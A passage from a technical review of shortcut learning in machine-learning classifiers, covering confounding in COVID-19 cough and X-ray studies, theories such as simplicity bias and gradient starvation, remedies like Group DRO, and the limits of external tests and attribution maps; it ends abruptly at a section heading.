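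The researchers therefore compared the audio classifier with one that used only reported symptoms and personal details such as age. They sampled test participants to resemble the general population. Of the infected participants, 65% had symptoms, and the infected and uninfected groups had the same age distribution and equal numbers of men and women. The researchers varied how many uninfected participants had symptoms, since this depends on what other illnesses are circulating.

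| Uninfected people with symptoms | Audio | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.746 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| 20% | 0.733 | 0.757 | 0.787 |
| 30% | 0.716 | 0.733 | 0.761 |

The questionnaire scored higher than audio in every case. In the 20% case, asking people only whether they had any symptoms gives an AUC of ½ × (0.65 + 0.80) = 0.725, about the same as the network's.

Coppock and colleagues repeated the comparison on a separate dataset from *Sounds of COVID-19* (Han, Xia and colleagues, 2022). The questionnaire had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.68 for Coppock and colleagues' network and 0.66 for Han and colleagues' network, so the result does not seem specific to one network design.

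Adding audio to the questionnaire raised the AUC from 0.757 to 0.787 in the 20% case. The gain was far too consistent to be chance, and it is the study's best evidence that recordings contain information the questionnaire missed. But the disease may not account for the whole gain. The researchers balanced age, gender and symptoms in this test but did not report balancing the recruitment route, so other differences between the two groups of recruits could have contributed.

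Whether such a gain matters also depends on the cost of false alarms. Let p be the share of people infected, R the number of infections prevented by isolating an infected person, and c the harm of isolating anyone, measured in infections. If a missed case does no extra harm, Coppock and colleagues' formula for the benefit of each test becomes

benefit = p × (R − c) × sensitivity − (1 − p) × c × (1 − specificity)

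With 2% infected, R = 1 and c = 0.02, the yes-or-no question prevents the equivalent of about 9 infections per 1,000 tests. If c is 0.2 instead, the benefit is negative, because the question flags many uninfected people and the harm to them outweighs the infections prevented. The researchers compared the questionnaire with and without audio over a range of such values, and neither version was always better.

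### When matching removes too much

If COVID-19 makes people cough, a classifier that detects the cough has detected a real effect of the disease, but matching participants on cough keeps this ability from improving its score. Matching is still the right test for a tool meant to improve on a questionnaire, because the questionnaire already records whether someone has a cough.

The 0.619 score understates performance for other uses. Coppock and colleagues mention passive monitoring and people with a reason to lie about their symptoms. For these, the score of about 0.73 from the simulated population is more relevant because it includes the effect of audible symptoms. It is still well below the 0.846 from the random split.

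Few infected people had been recruited through REACT-1, so matching on recruitment route left mostly Test and Trace participants, and 93% of the matched set had symptoms. Only about 63 of its 907 infected people had none. The matched score is therefore weak evidence about detecting infection in people without symptoms, which Laguarta and colleagues had claimed to do perfectly.

### What matching leaves behind

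Matching can balance only the variables researchers have measured and chosen to match on. As a check, Pigoli and colleagues compared the simplest of the three audio classifiers with a baseline that used the questionnaire and personal details but no audio.

| Test set | Audio | Questionnaire and personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Unfamiliar groups | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Matched | 0.60 | 0.59 |

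The matched variables alone would give 0.5, so the baseline's 0.59 on the matched set must come from differences that the matching did not remove. For example, the matching did not cover fever or loss of smell, and people in the same ten-year age band can differ in age. Audio scored almost the same, so its score above 0.5 might also come from such differences, though the similar scores do not prove this.

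Some possible confounders are missing from the data. Participants did not describe the room they were in, and some may not have reported every symptom. Budd and colleagues note that surroundings and emotional state can affect a deliberate cough. Most participants also learned their test result around the time they took part, and people who know they are infected may record themselves in a different place or mood.

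In the 2023 version, Coppock and colleagues describe two attempts to find out how much of the remaining score came from unmeasured confounders. They first built a deliberately weak classifier that used only a few of the main ways in which uninfected people's recordings differ from one another. They limited it to roughly the point where it could tell coughing from laughing. They reasoned that a classifier too weak for that task could not detect COVID-19, so the people it classified correctly probably had a confounder in their recordings. When they removed those people, the main network's balanced accuracy, the mean of its sensitivity and specificity, fell from 0.59 to 0.51.

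That fall is hard to interpret, because removing the people one classifier gets right will lower the score of any other classifier that tends to be right about the same people, even if both are detecting the disease.

In the second attempt, the researchers replaced each infected participant's recording with the most similar one from an uninfected participant. The AUC of the simplest classifier fell from 0.60 to 0.55. Because every recording now came from an uninfected person, they attributed the remaining 0.05 above chance to confounders. But COVID-19 might make people hoarse, as a cold does, and the most similar uninfected person might be hoarse too. The researchers call their results inconclusive, and the 0.62 could still include a weak effect of the disease.

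### Later work with cough recordings

Newer audio models have not meaningfully improved the results. In 2026, He and colleagues tested three on the matched British data and obtained AUCs between 0.54 and 0.58.

Matching on fewer variables can leave the main problem in place. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) balanced two other public collections by age and gender. On one of them, Coswara, their best model had an AUC of 0.82. But they used only healthy people as the uninfected class, excluding those with other respiratory illnesses, so a model could succeed by telling ill people from well ones. When they trained models on one collection and tested them on the other, the AUC was between 0.43 and 0.68.

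Some researchers still use the British recordings without matching. In *SympCoughNet*, Lin, Weng and colleagues (2025) gave a network both the coughs and the reported symptoms. They reported an AUC of 0.947 on held-out participants and concluded that symptoms improve detection from audio. Pigoli and colleagues had already reached an AUC of 0.95 without using any recordings, on a random split of about half the same participants.

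## Why training settles on a shortcut, and what changes that

The network in the British cough study seems to have learned mainly to recognise symptoms. Symptoms predicted the label well in that dataset, and training lowers the average error by using features that predict well. This does not explain every shortcut, because networks also use shortcuts when other features predict the label equally well or better. Researchers have proposed several explanations, which suggest different remedies.

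### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to arrive at simple rules even when more complex ones would work. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by counting the straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes as well as the feature allows. If all positives have values above zero and all negatives below, one piece is enough. If the classes alternate in five bands across the feature's range, the boundary needs four pieces.

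The researchers built each example from 50 numbers, one simple feature and 49 five-band features. Any one of the 50 was enough to classify every example correctly. To find out which features the trained networks used, the researchers shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while shuffling all 49 others changed almost nothing. The networks could learn the five-band features, since they reached 100% accuracy when the simple one was missing.

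Images gave the same result. Shah and colleagues placed a handwritten 0 above every photograph of a car and a handwritten 1 above every photograph of a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digits, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature could classify only 95% of examples correctly, while each complex feature could classify all of them. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on held-out examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and 99.9%, so they had apparently memorised most of the training examples that the simple feature got wrong. A developer who saw only the 95% score would not know that a perfect rule existed.

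Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this for a network with one hidden layer, d inputs and k hidden units. One input is a simple feature, one is a three-band feature, and the rest are noise. After a few training steps, the sizes of the weights are, with high probability,

simple feature: about 2/√k

three-band feature: at most of order 1/(√(dk) × log d)

The ratio between them therefore grows at least as fast as √d. The test error is already very small by then. The theorem covers only these first steps, so the evidence about fully trained networks comes from the experiments.

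Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that such demonstrations use partly artificial data because the field has no general definition of a feature. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a lung shadow, for example. Delzer and Bender offer some support for the idea that networks favour simpler features. They trained networks on two image tasks in which a confounder agreed with the label 98% of the time. In artificial pictures of small squares, the confounder was the brightness of the background, and the network was right on 51% of test images from which the link had been removed. In photographs of faces, the confounder was the person's gender, a more complex feature, and accuracy averaged 73% across the four combinations of gender and label. The tasks also differed in the kind of image and in what the network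 was supposed to detect, so complexity may not explain the whole difference.

### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a common feature slows the learning of a rarer one. The gradient determines the direction and amount by which training adjusts each weight, and its size depends on the remaining error. Once one feature makes the predictions nearly right, little error remains, so the model learns other features slowly.

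Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, is enough to show the effect. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results, and turns the sum into a probability:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

P(disease) = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose that x₁ is a bold scanner mark, with the value 3 in every diseased image and −3 in every healthy one, and x₂ is a faint lung shadow, with the values 1 and −1. Unlike the clues in the earlier scanner example, both are perfect predictors. Let both weights start at zero, and let r be the probability that the classifier gives to the wrong answer. If training proceeds in very small steps, the weights grow at these rates:

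growth of w₁ = 3r

growth of w₂ = r

r = 1 / (1 + e^(3w₁ + w₂))

At the start, r is 0.5. As the mark's weight grows, r falls, which slows the growth of the shadow's weight too. The table compares this with training on the shadow alone. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Training time | r with both features | Shadow's weight with both | r with shadow alone | Shadow's weight alone |
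|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.010 | 4.57 |

At time 10, the classifier trained on both features looks better, since it gives the right answer a 99% probability. At a hospital whose scanners print no mark, it would give a diseased patient with a shadow a 61% chance of disease, compared with 90% from the classifier trained on the shadow alone. If the mark wrongly indicated no disease, it would give that patient a 2.5% chance. Longer training would hardly help, because the shadow's weight would reach 2.18 only after about 29 million times as much training.

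*Gradient Starvation* (2020) formally defines one feature as starving another if strengthening the first lowers the trained network's response to the second. In the example, a mark of size 5 instead of 3 would reduce the shadow's weight at time 10 from 0.46 to 0.21. The paper proves that starvation occurs in a simplified network with two interacting features of unequal strength, when training uses the same loss as logistic regression.

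Starvation is severe only if the strong feature leaves almost no error. In the original scanner example, the mark was wrong for 5% of images, and these exceptions would keep producing error until logistic regression weighed both clues correctly. A large network can instead memorise the exceptions. In seven of Delzer and Bender's nine experiments, the network classified every training image correctly. On new images, its accuracy for the worst combination of label and confounder ranged from 1% to 42%.

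The paper also proposes a remedy, spectral decoupling, which penalises large scores:

loss = usual loss + (λ/2) × score²

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty, which discourages the network from becoming very confident from one feature alone. Some error therefore remains, and the network can learn other features from it. On the coloured digits described earlier, where the link between colour and label reverses at test, the penalty raised accuracy from 23.7% to 68.4%, not far below the 73.0% for greyscale digits. The penalised network still learned the colours, but it also learned the shapes, and colour no longer outweighed shape in its predictions. The researchers chose the settings using the test data, so a developer without such data could expect lower accuracy.

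### Predictive features and available features

The logistic regression relied on the mark because it was bigger, although the shadow was just as reliable. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes these two properties. They call a feature predictive if it often agrees with the label, and available if a network can easily extract it from the input.

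To vary the two independently, they generated data from a shortcut feature zₛ and an intended feature z꜀. They set how often each agreed with the label, and then combined them into an input of 100 numbers:

input = αₛzₛuₛ + α꜀z꜀u꜀

The u's are random directions, and each α sets the size of its feature. Raising αₛ makes the shortcut more available without making it more reliable. Because the best classifier for such data may use both features, the researchers measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than that classifier did.

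The intended feature agreed with the label 90% of the time. When the shortcut agreed only 85% of the time but was 64 times as large, the networks relied on it too much, and deeper networks did so more. In an image version, the two features were the colours of a circle and a square. A standard image network relied more on the colour of the larger shape, even when that colour was less predictive. This may help explain why networks often use backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the object does.

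Hermann and colleagues found that linear models, which include logistic regression, were relatively free of this bias. This does not contradict the starved logistic regression above, because both of its features predicted the label perfectly, so the data did not determine how to weight them. In Hermann and colleagues' data, the classes overlapped, and the remaining errors could push a linear model towards the right weights.

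### Underspecification, and where the explanations compete

A task is underspecified when rules that work differently get equally good test scores. Suppose two rules each classify 98% of held-out images correctly. Whenever they disagree about a yes-or-no label, one of them is wrong, so they can disagree on at most 2% + 2% = 4% of the images. If images on which they disagree make up 60% of cases at another hospital, and the first rule is right about all of them, its accuracy there will be 60 percentage points higher than the second rule's. D'Amour and colleagues found that the random numbers used at the start of training can determine which of these rules a model learns.

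*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that training has no basis for favouring one of two features if both lower the loss by the same amount. This is true of the loss, but Shah and colleagues showed that the training procedure can still favour one consistently, as their networks relied on the simple feature across several designs and training methods. Developers can look for such a preference in their own case by training the same network several times from different random starting points. The runs should rely on the same feature if the preference is systematic, and may differ if the choice is arbitrary.

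Underspecification also cannot explain the experiment in which the complex features were perfect and the simple one was not, because a rule using the complex features would have had a higher test score. None of these explanations is needed for the original scanner mark, because even an unbiased search for the lowest error would have found it.

A further disagreement concerns whether the loss is to blame. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed linear networks trained on squared error, the square of the difference between the output and the label. With this loss, a strong feature does not starve a weak one. Each is learned at its own speed:

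share still to learn = e^(−st)

Here t is training time and s is the feature's speed. If one feature's speed is ten times another's, the slow feature is 37% learned when the fast one reaches 99%, but the slow one can catch up later.

Lim and colleagues found that common features can still dominate at the end of training. They treat the data as groups of similar images, such as waterbirds photographed on water. If the groups' average images point in perpendicular directions, the final weight for a group's direction is

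weight = πm / (v + πm²)

where π is the group's share of the data, m is the length of its average image, and v is how much images vary within groups. Take m = 1, and compare a group with 47.5% of the images to one with 2.5%. If v = 1, the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a ratio of 13. If v = 0.001, they are 1.00 and 0.96. The imbalance comes from the variation within groups, and Lim and colleagues show that it can persist even with spectral decoupling.

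This also qualifies the finding that linear models are relatively unbiased, since Hermann and colleagues' proof assumes that images vary little within each class. The two results are still compatible, because Hermann and colleagues changed how large a feature was, while Lim and colleagues mostly changed how many images shared it, which also affects how well the feature predicts the label. Several mechanisms may operate in the same network.

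### What each remedy must be told

Most remedies rely on exceptions, the images in which the confounder contradicts the label. In the original scanner example, about 3,800 of the 8,000 training images are diseased and have the mark, and about 3,800 are healthy and lack it. The exceptions are about 200 diseased images without the mark and about 200 healthy images with it.

Balancing gives all four groups equal weight, for instance by repeating every exception 19 times. The mark is then right only half the time, while the shadow is still right 80% of the time. Developers can balance the data this way only if they know the label and the confounder for every training image. Repetition adds no new exceptions, so the network can still memorise the existing ones. Equal numbers also do not guarantee equal results. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that simplicity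 bias can do harm in balanced data without obvious shortcuts, if one group is harder to learn than another.

Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks in 2020, changes what training tries to minimise. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while Group DRO minimises

the largest, over all groups g, of the average loss in group g

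The mark rule has the lower average error, 5% against 20%, but it is wrong about every exception, so its error in its worst group is 100%. If the two clues err independently, the shadow rule's error is about 20% in every group. Group DRO would therefore favour the shadow rule. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups with high losses. It needs a group label for every training and validation image. It also needs strong limits on memorisation, because a network that has memorised the exceptions has a low training loss in every group.

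Retraining only the last layer requires fewer labels. An image network first turns the picture into a list of numbers, and its last layer combines these into an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) assume that the earlier layers have learned the target signal as well as the shortcut, but that the last layer gives the shortcut too much weight. They therefore retrain this layer on a smaller set with equal numbers from each group, preferably using images the network has not seen. Developers need group labels only for this set, but the rarest group limits its size. If starvation has kept the target signal out of the earlier layers altogether, retraining the last layer cannot recover it.

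Feature separation divides the network's internal list of numbers into two parts. One predicts the disease and the other predicts the confounder. A penalty discourages the two parts from sharing information:

loss = prediction loss for both + λ × dependence between the parts

This method requires a confounder label for every training image. A related method, adversarial learning, trains a second classifier to predict the confounder from the network's internal activations, and trains the rest of the network to make that prediction fail.

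### The 2026 comparisons

Müller and Berens compared balancing with several versions of feature separation, each using a different measure of dependence. One of their tasks was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lungs, in chest X-rays. They chose the training images so that the patient's sex agreed with the diagnosis 95% of the time, and reversed this link in one of the test sets.

| Method | AUC, original test set | AUC, link reversed | Sex identified from the disease part | Minutes to train |
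|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 6 |
| Balancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 2 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and balancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 3 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 52 |

Balancing alone accounted for nearly all the improvement in AUC. Adding distance correlation raised the score by 0.01, much less than the variation between training runs, though it did remove more information about sex from the part of the network that predicted the disease. It was more useful on eye scans that the researchers had artificially distorted. With the link reversed, the AUC on those scans was 0.74 after ordinary training, 0.90 with balancing and 0.98 with both. Across the researchers' datasets, the remedies generally helped less when the link in the training data was weaker.

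Delzer and Bender tested a harder case with very few exceptions. Most of their datasets had 800 training images, with only eight in each rare group, and 200 validation images, with two in each rare group. They compared Group DRO and last-layer retraining with three methods that use explanations of the network's behaviour. Two of these methods locate the confounder in the network's internal numbers, and then one removes it while the other penalises the network for responding to it.

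The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation, generates new exceptions. It alters an image just enough to change the network's answer, and a teacher says whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, the altered image joins the training set under its original label. Averaging the published results over all nine experiments gives these accuracies:

| Correction | Average of the four groups | Worst group |
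|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 22% |
| Retraining the last layer | 69% | 36% |
| Group DRO | 71% | 48% |
| Removing the confounder internally | 75% | 48% |
| Penalising the response to it | 79% | 61% |
| Generating new exceptions | 84% | 63% |

Unlike the other methods, the winning method had a teacher network, standing in for a human expert, that was trained on data without the misleading link. Bender had also helped to develop the method. Last-layer retraining had to use images that the network had already been trained on and usually classified perfectly, which left little error to correct. In the one dataset with 93 images in the smallest group, last-layer retraining raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 82.7%, close to the best result of 83.9%.

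These figures also apply only when someone has recorded the confounder. When Delzer and Bender tried to recover the groups with a tool that sorts images by how the network classifies them, they got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. When a rare group has two validation images, each image changes its accuracy by 50 percentage points, which makes it hard to choose good settings for any of these methods.

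### When no image breaks the link

Under worst-case confounding, as in the early COVID-19 collections, no images break the link between source and disease, so these remedies cannot work. Group DRO cannot calculate the average loss of an empty group. The balanced set for retraining the last layer would also be empty, since its size depends on the smallest group. Feature separation would try to make two parts of the network independent while training both to predict the same label, because source and disease coincide in those images. Adversarial learning would remove information about the disease along with information about the source.

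Generating exceptions can still work, as Delzer and Bender note, but only because the teacher knows something that the training labels do not reveal. Fel and colleagues show another way to bring in such knowledge. They trained a network to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds using 2,066 pictures in which every landbird was on land and every waterbird on water. They also had pictures of 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without labels for the kind of bird. From these pairs, they calculated the direction v in which the network's internal numbers changed with the background, and penalised the network for using it:

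loss = usual loss + λ × average of (change in score along v)²

Accuracy in the worst group rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%, depending on how the change was measured. The direction had to be updated during training because, when it was kept fixed, the network encoded the background in a different direction, where the penalty no longer applied.

They then used an AI agent to find the features to penalise. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, and the confounder was the chest drain that treats it. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both, and half showed neither. The researchers broke the internal numbers of a pretrained X-ray network into 12,288 simpler features and kept the 120 that best separated the two classes. Without drain labels, the agent, the language model Claude Opus 5.5, scored how likely each feature was to be something other than evidence of the disease. It picked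 out drains, heart-monitor leads, printed text and image borders.

Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy in the worst group, and training on balanced data reached 56.0%. With the agent's features, several versions of the penalty did at least as well as training on balanced data.

However, the method still needed exceptions to the link between pneumothorax and drains. To turn the agent's choices into directions, Fel and colleagues used 600 X-rays, 150 from each combination of pneumothorax and drain, so half of them broke the link. Assembling that set required drain labels, and the researchers also used drain labels to choose the best settings on validation images. The test set had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changed a group's accuracy by four percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can name plausible shortcuts, but it does not establish that developers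 can correct them using only a collection in which the link is perfect.

### Do larger models and datasets help?

Some results suggest that larger and more varied datasets help. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network scored highest at an unfamiliar hospital when they trained it on images from two hospital systems. A larger dataset also contains more images that break the link between the shortcut and the label, even if their share stays the same. If that share is 2%, a collection of 1,000 images has 20 of them and a collection of a million has 20,000. Delzer and Bender note that Group DRO and last-layer retraining had worked well in earlier studies with hundreds of images in the rare groups.

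Large pretrained models may also make correction easier. Fel and colleagues argue that larger models represent abstract concepts in a form that is easier to read and adjust. When they kept a pretrained image model fixed in the bird task and trained only the classifier on top, their penalties brought the classifier's score close to the result for balanced data. But pretraining did not prevent the shortcut, since the network that scored 51.6% before correction had started from the same pretrained model.

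Other evidence suggests that size alone does not stop a network from relying on a shortcut. Hermann and colleagues found that adding layers increased reliance on the shortcut while the data stayed the same. Shah and colleagues trained a network with 2,000 hidden units on one simple feature and 249 complex ones, and it still used only the simple one. These were small networks trained on artificial data, so the results are weak evidence about the largest current models, but they show that extra capacity can go unused.

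More data can also strengthen a misleading link if the new images come from sources with different rates of disease. Müller and Berens warn that merging images from several hospitals can do this even in very large collections. They add that selecting images carefully has sometimes improved performance on outside data, even with fewer images. They propose testing feature separation on larger collections, such as the UK Biobank, to see whether scale reduces shortcut learning in medical images.

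## What external tests and explanations can show

Most remedies for shortcut learning start from a known shortcut, so developers first need to find out whether their classifier has one. They want to show that the classifier uses the target signal, but nobody can observe this directly. They can observe a score at another hospital, a highlighted region or a changed output. Each of these supports the claim only if some further assumption is true.

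### A score from another hospital

A classifier that relies on a shortcut should do badly in an external test at a new hospital, assuming the shortcut no longer predicts the label there. Researchers also infer a shortcut from a lower score, which assumes that nothing else lowered the score.

A classifier may score lower on an external test because the new patients are harder to diagnose. AUC is an average over the positive cases. Suppose a classifier has an AUC of 0.95 for severe disease and 0.70 for mild disease. If 80% of the diseased patients are severely ill, its overall AUC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90. If only 20% are, the same classifier has an AUC of 0.75.

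*The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* includes a check for such differences. MAGENTA predicts whether a patient admitted with a flare-up of chronic lung disease will die in hospital. Before testing it on new patients, the researchers fitted another model to tell the new patients from the original ones. That model had an AUC of 0.65, which indicates a moderate difference between the groups. MAGENTA's own AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.75 on the new patients. The difference between the groups may explain some of this fall, but the AUC of 0.65 does not measure how much.

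Labels can differ too. Let a be the share of patients with a "disease" label who really have the disease, and b the share of patients with a "healthy" label who really are healthy. If mislabelled patients look like others of their true class, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a + b − 1) × (true AUC − 0.5)

With a = 0.80 and b = 0.95, a classifier whose true AUC is 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of only 0.80. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (Cohen, Hashir and colleagues, 2020) presents evidence that chest X-ray models transfer poorly between datasets because of differences in the labels, not the images. The datasets were labeled in different ways. According to *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), software extracted the labels for two large American collections from radiologists' reports, while for a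 Spanish collection people reviewed 27% of the labels by hand.

A good external score can mislead because the new site may share the same confounder, as with chest drains, or the same way of selecting patients. Xie, Puttock and colleagues (2026), in *Cohort vs case–control design for transformer-based prediction of asthma exacerbations*, trained networks on health records from Southern California to predict asthma attacks, and tested them there and in a second health system. Some networks predicted from a reference date whether a patient would have an attack within a year, and their AUC was 0.70 in California and 0.71 in the second system. For the other networks, the researchers selected asthma visits according to whether an attack followed, and the AUC was 0.85 in both places.

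The selection method changed the score by about 0.15, but the external test showed no drop because the researchers had selected records the same way at both sites. The higher score does not prove that those networks used a shortcut, since predicting from a visit may be an easier task. However, 0.70 was the more relevant figure for a clinic that wanted forecasts from an ordinary date, and the clinic could not have learned this from the external score of 0.85.

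A small drop in a poor measure of performance can hide a serious failure. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* describes a competition to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUC generally fell only slightly at a new hospital, but on a measure of timely warning, the predictions there scored worse than making no predictions.

### Comparing two classifiers at the same sites

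Testing two classifiers on the same outside patients removes some of this ambiguity. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) did this with two COVID-19 networks in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*. They trained one on COVIDx, a public collection released by the developers of COVID-Net. They trained the other on a similar number of X-rays from Henry Ford Health, an American hospital group, where the infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and months.

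| Training images | AUC, own test set | Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC, several institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The Henry Ford network kept its score on the outside images, which shows that an AUC of at least 0.75 was possible on them. Harder patients or poorer labels could therefore explain a fall from 1.00 to about 0.75, but not the COVIDx network's further drop of 0.17 to 0.18 on the same images. The comparison does not identify what the COVIDx network had learned instead of signs of disease.

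Developers can test a suspected confounder more directly by changing its link to the label within the test data. Müller and Berens tested their networks on one subset that reversed the link between sex and diagnosis and another that had no link. Both subsets came from the same collection, so a new scanner or labelling rule could not explain a difference in results between them. This method works only for recorded confounders.

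### How attribution maps work

A developer can produce attribution maps without data from a second hospital or a list of confounders. A map that highlights the lungs shows that the classifier relies on signs of the disease only if the map marks what the classifier uses and the cue it uses in the lungs is a sign of the disease.

The simplest kind of map records how much the classifier's score would respond to a tiny change in each pixel:

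attribution of pixel i = change in score / change in brightness of pixel i

For the rule score = 3x₁ + x₂, the attributions are 3 and 1. A network's response varies from image to image, so the procedure calculates them separately for each image. SmoothGrad, a common refinement, averages the attributions over several copies of the image with random noise added. Other methods hide patches of the image and record how the score changes.

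Such maps are most useful when the shortcut sits in one visible place, such as the source tag on the horse pictures. Contrast has no such place. Suppose a classifier rates an X-ray as more likely to show disease the higher its contrast, measured by how far the n pixels lie from their mean brightness m:

score = (1/n) × [(x₁ − m)² + … + (xₙ − m)²]

attribution of pixel i = (2/n) × (xᵢ − m)

The attributions are largest in magnitude for the brightest and darkest pixels, which in a chest X-ray include the bones and the air-filled lungs. The classifier would give the same score if someone shuffled all the pixels, but a doctor could take the attribution map as a sign that it examines the lungs.

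### Looking for a shortcut nobody has named

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help people who do not know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. To create faulty networks, they added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They checked that a network relied on this cue by adding it to images the network had put in other classes. The network counted as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the class with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10% did.

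The maps were compared using a similarity score on which 0.2 to 0.4 counts as weak and anything over 0.75 as high. The results below are for the hospital tag on hand X-rays, with the map computed in four ways.

| Comparison | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Faulty network on tagged images, compared with an ideal map marking only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
| Sound network on tagged images, compared with the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
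| Faulty and sound networks on untagged images | 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods, 0.75 for the fourth |

The maps highlighted the tag when the researchers supplied tagged images. But they also highlighted it moderately for networks that ignored it, which could cause a false alarm. None of the methods reliably revealed when a network relied on the blurred background.

The untagged images represent the case of a user who does not know about the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give such a user no clear warning. By their own rule of thumb, however, three of the methods produced only weakly similar maps for the faulty and sound networks. But a user normally has no sound network for comparison and would not know what the difference meant. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in reply that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts, and proposes a common way to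 compare explanation methods on that task.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who saw only the faulty classifier's predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who also saw explanations, but weren't warned about shortcuts, gave a median of 3 with each of the three types of explanation. One type, a ranking of the most influential training examples, also lowered the median rating of a sound classifier to 3.

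Among people who had been warned, only TCAV explanations, which measure how strongly the output depends on a concept the user supplies, brought the faulty classifier's rating down to 2. The explanations therefore made people more doubtful but seldom led them to reject the classifier. In the earlier wolf and husky experiment, most students did identify the snow, but snow is easy to see and to recognise as background.

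Even with a correct map, the user must decide whether a highlighted feature is a confounder, and whether its link to the label will hold where people use the classifier (*Feature salience*, 2026). Oh and Jin argue more generally that even a perfect combination of accuracy tests and explanations cannot establish that a model works as the disease does (*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, 2026). An accuracy test compares predictions with outcomes and an explanation describes the model, but neither contains information about how the disease produces its signs. That information has to come from elsewhere, for example from a radiologist who knows that a chest drain is a treatment.

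### Measuring what the data offer without the signal

A source-only baseline shows how high a classifier can score without the target signal. If the baseline reaches an AUC of 0.86, another classifier's AUC of 0.86 on the same data is not evidence that it uses the signal.

The method works for text as well as images. In one common task, a program reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) recounts that classifiers given only the second sentence have done substantially better than chance. The paper applies the same idea to a collection of fake news by giving classifiers only the metadata. It treats their success as a reason to examine the benchmark, not as proof that a particular model is faulty.

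Zhang and colleagues built baselines for contrast and sharpness, diffuse cues that maps can miss. They randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two groups, altered the contrast or sharpness of one group, and trained networks they call "detectives" to tell the groups apart. Since none of the images showed disease, the detectives could only learn the alteration.

Each detective had to pass two checks on the Henry Ford images. It had to be close to chance at separating infected from uninfected patients, to show that it was not responding to the disease itself. It also had to separate the two groups almost perfectly after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one group's images. The detectives passed both checks, and Zhang and colleagues then applied them to other image collections.

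| Collection | AUC of the sharpness detective | AUC of the contrast detective |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia region | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC | 0.45 | 0.53 |

Networks that had never seen a labelled case of COVID-19 could therefore separate the classes in COVIDx fairly well. Zhang and colleagues describe the other three collections as free of these shortcuts, which is approximately right, although some scores differ from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. The COVIDx result also fits the fall in the COVIDx network's score on images from outside that collection. It does not prove that the network used contrast or sharpness, because COVIDx may contain other source cues that are easier to learn.

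A low baseline score has a similar limitation. It rules out only the cues that the baseline can detect, so a collection on which both baselines score low could still contain text markers or differences in age. For the same reason, a classifier may beat its baseline by detecting more traces of the source rather than signs of the disease.

Hiding the region that contains the signal, as in the experiments with blacked-out lungs, can test either the data or a particular classifier. If researchers train a new network on the covered images, its score measures how well the rest of the image predicts the diagnosis. If they cover the images only when testing an existing network, a score that stays high means this network can classify them without the lungs. A drop in the score is harder to interpret, because the network was not trained on images with black squares and may respond to them unpredictably.

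### Editing one feature

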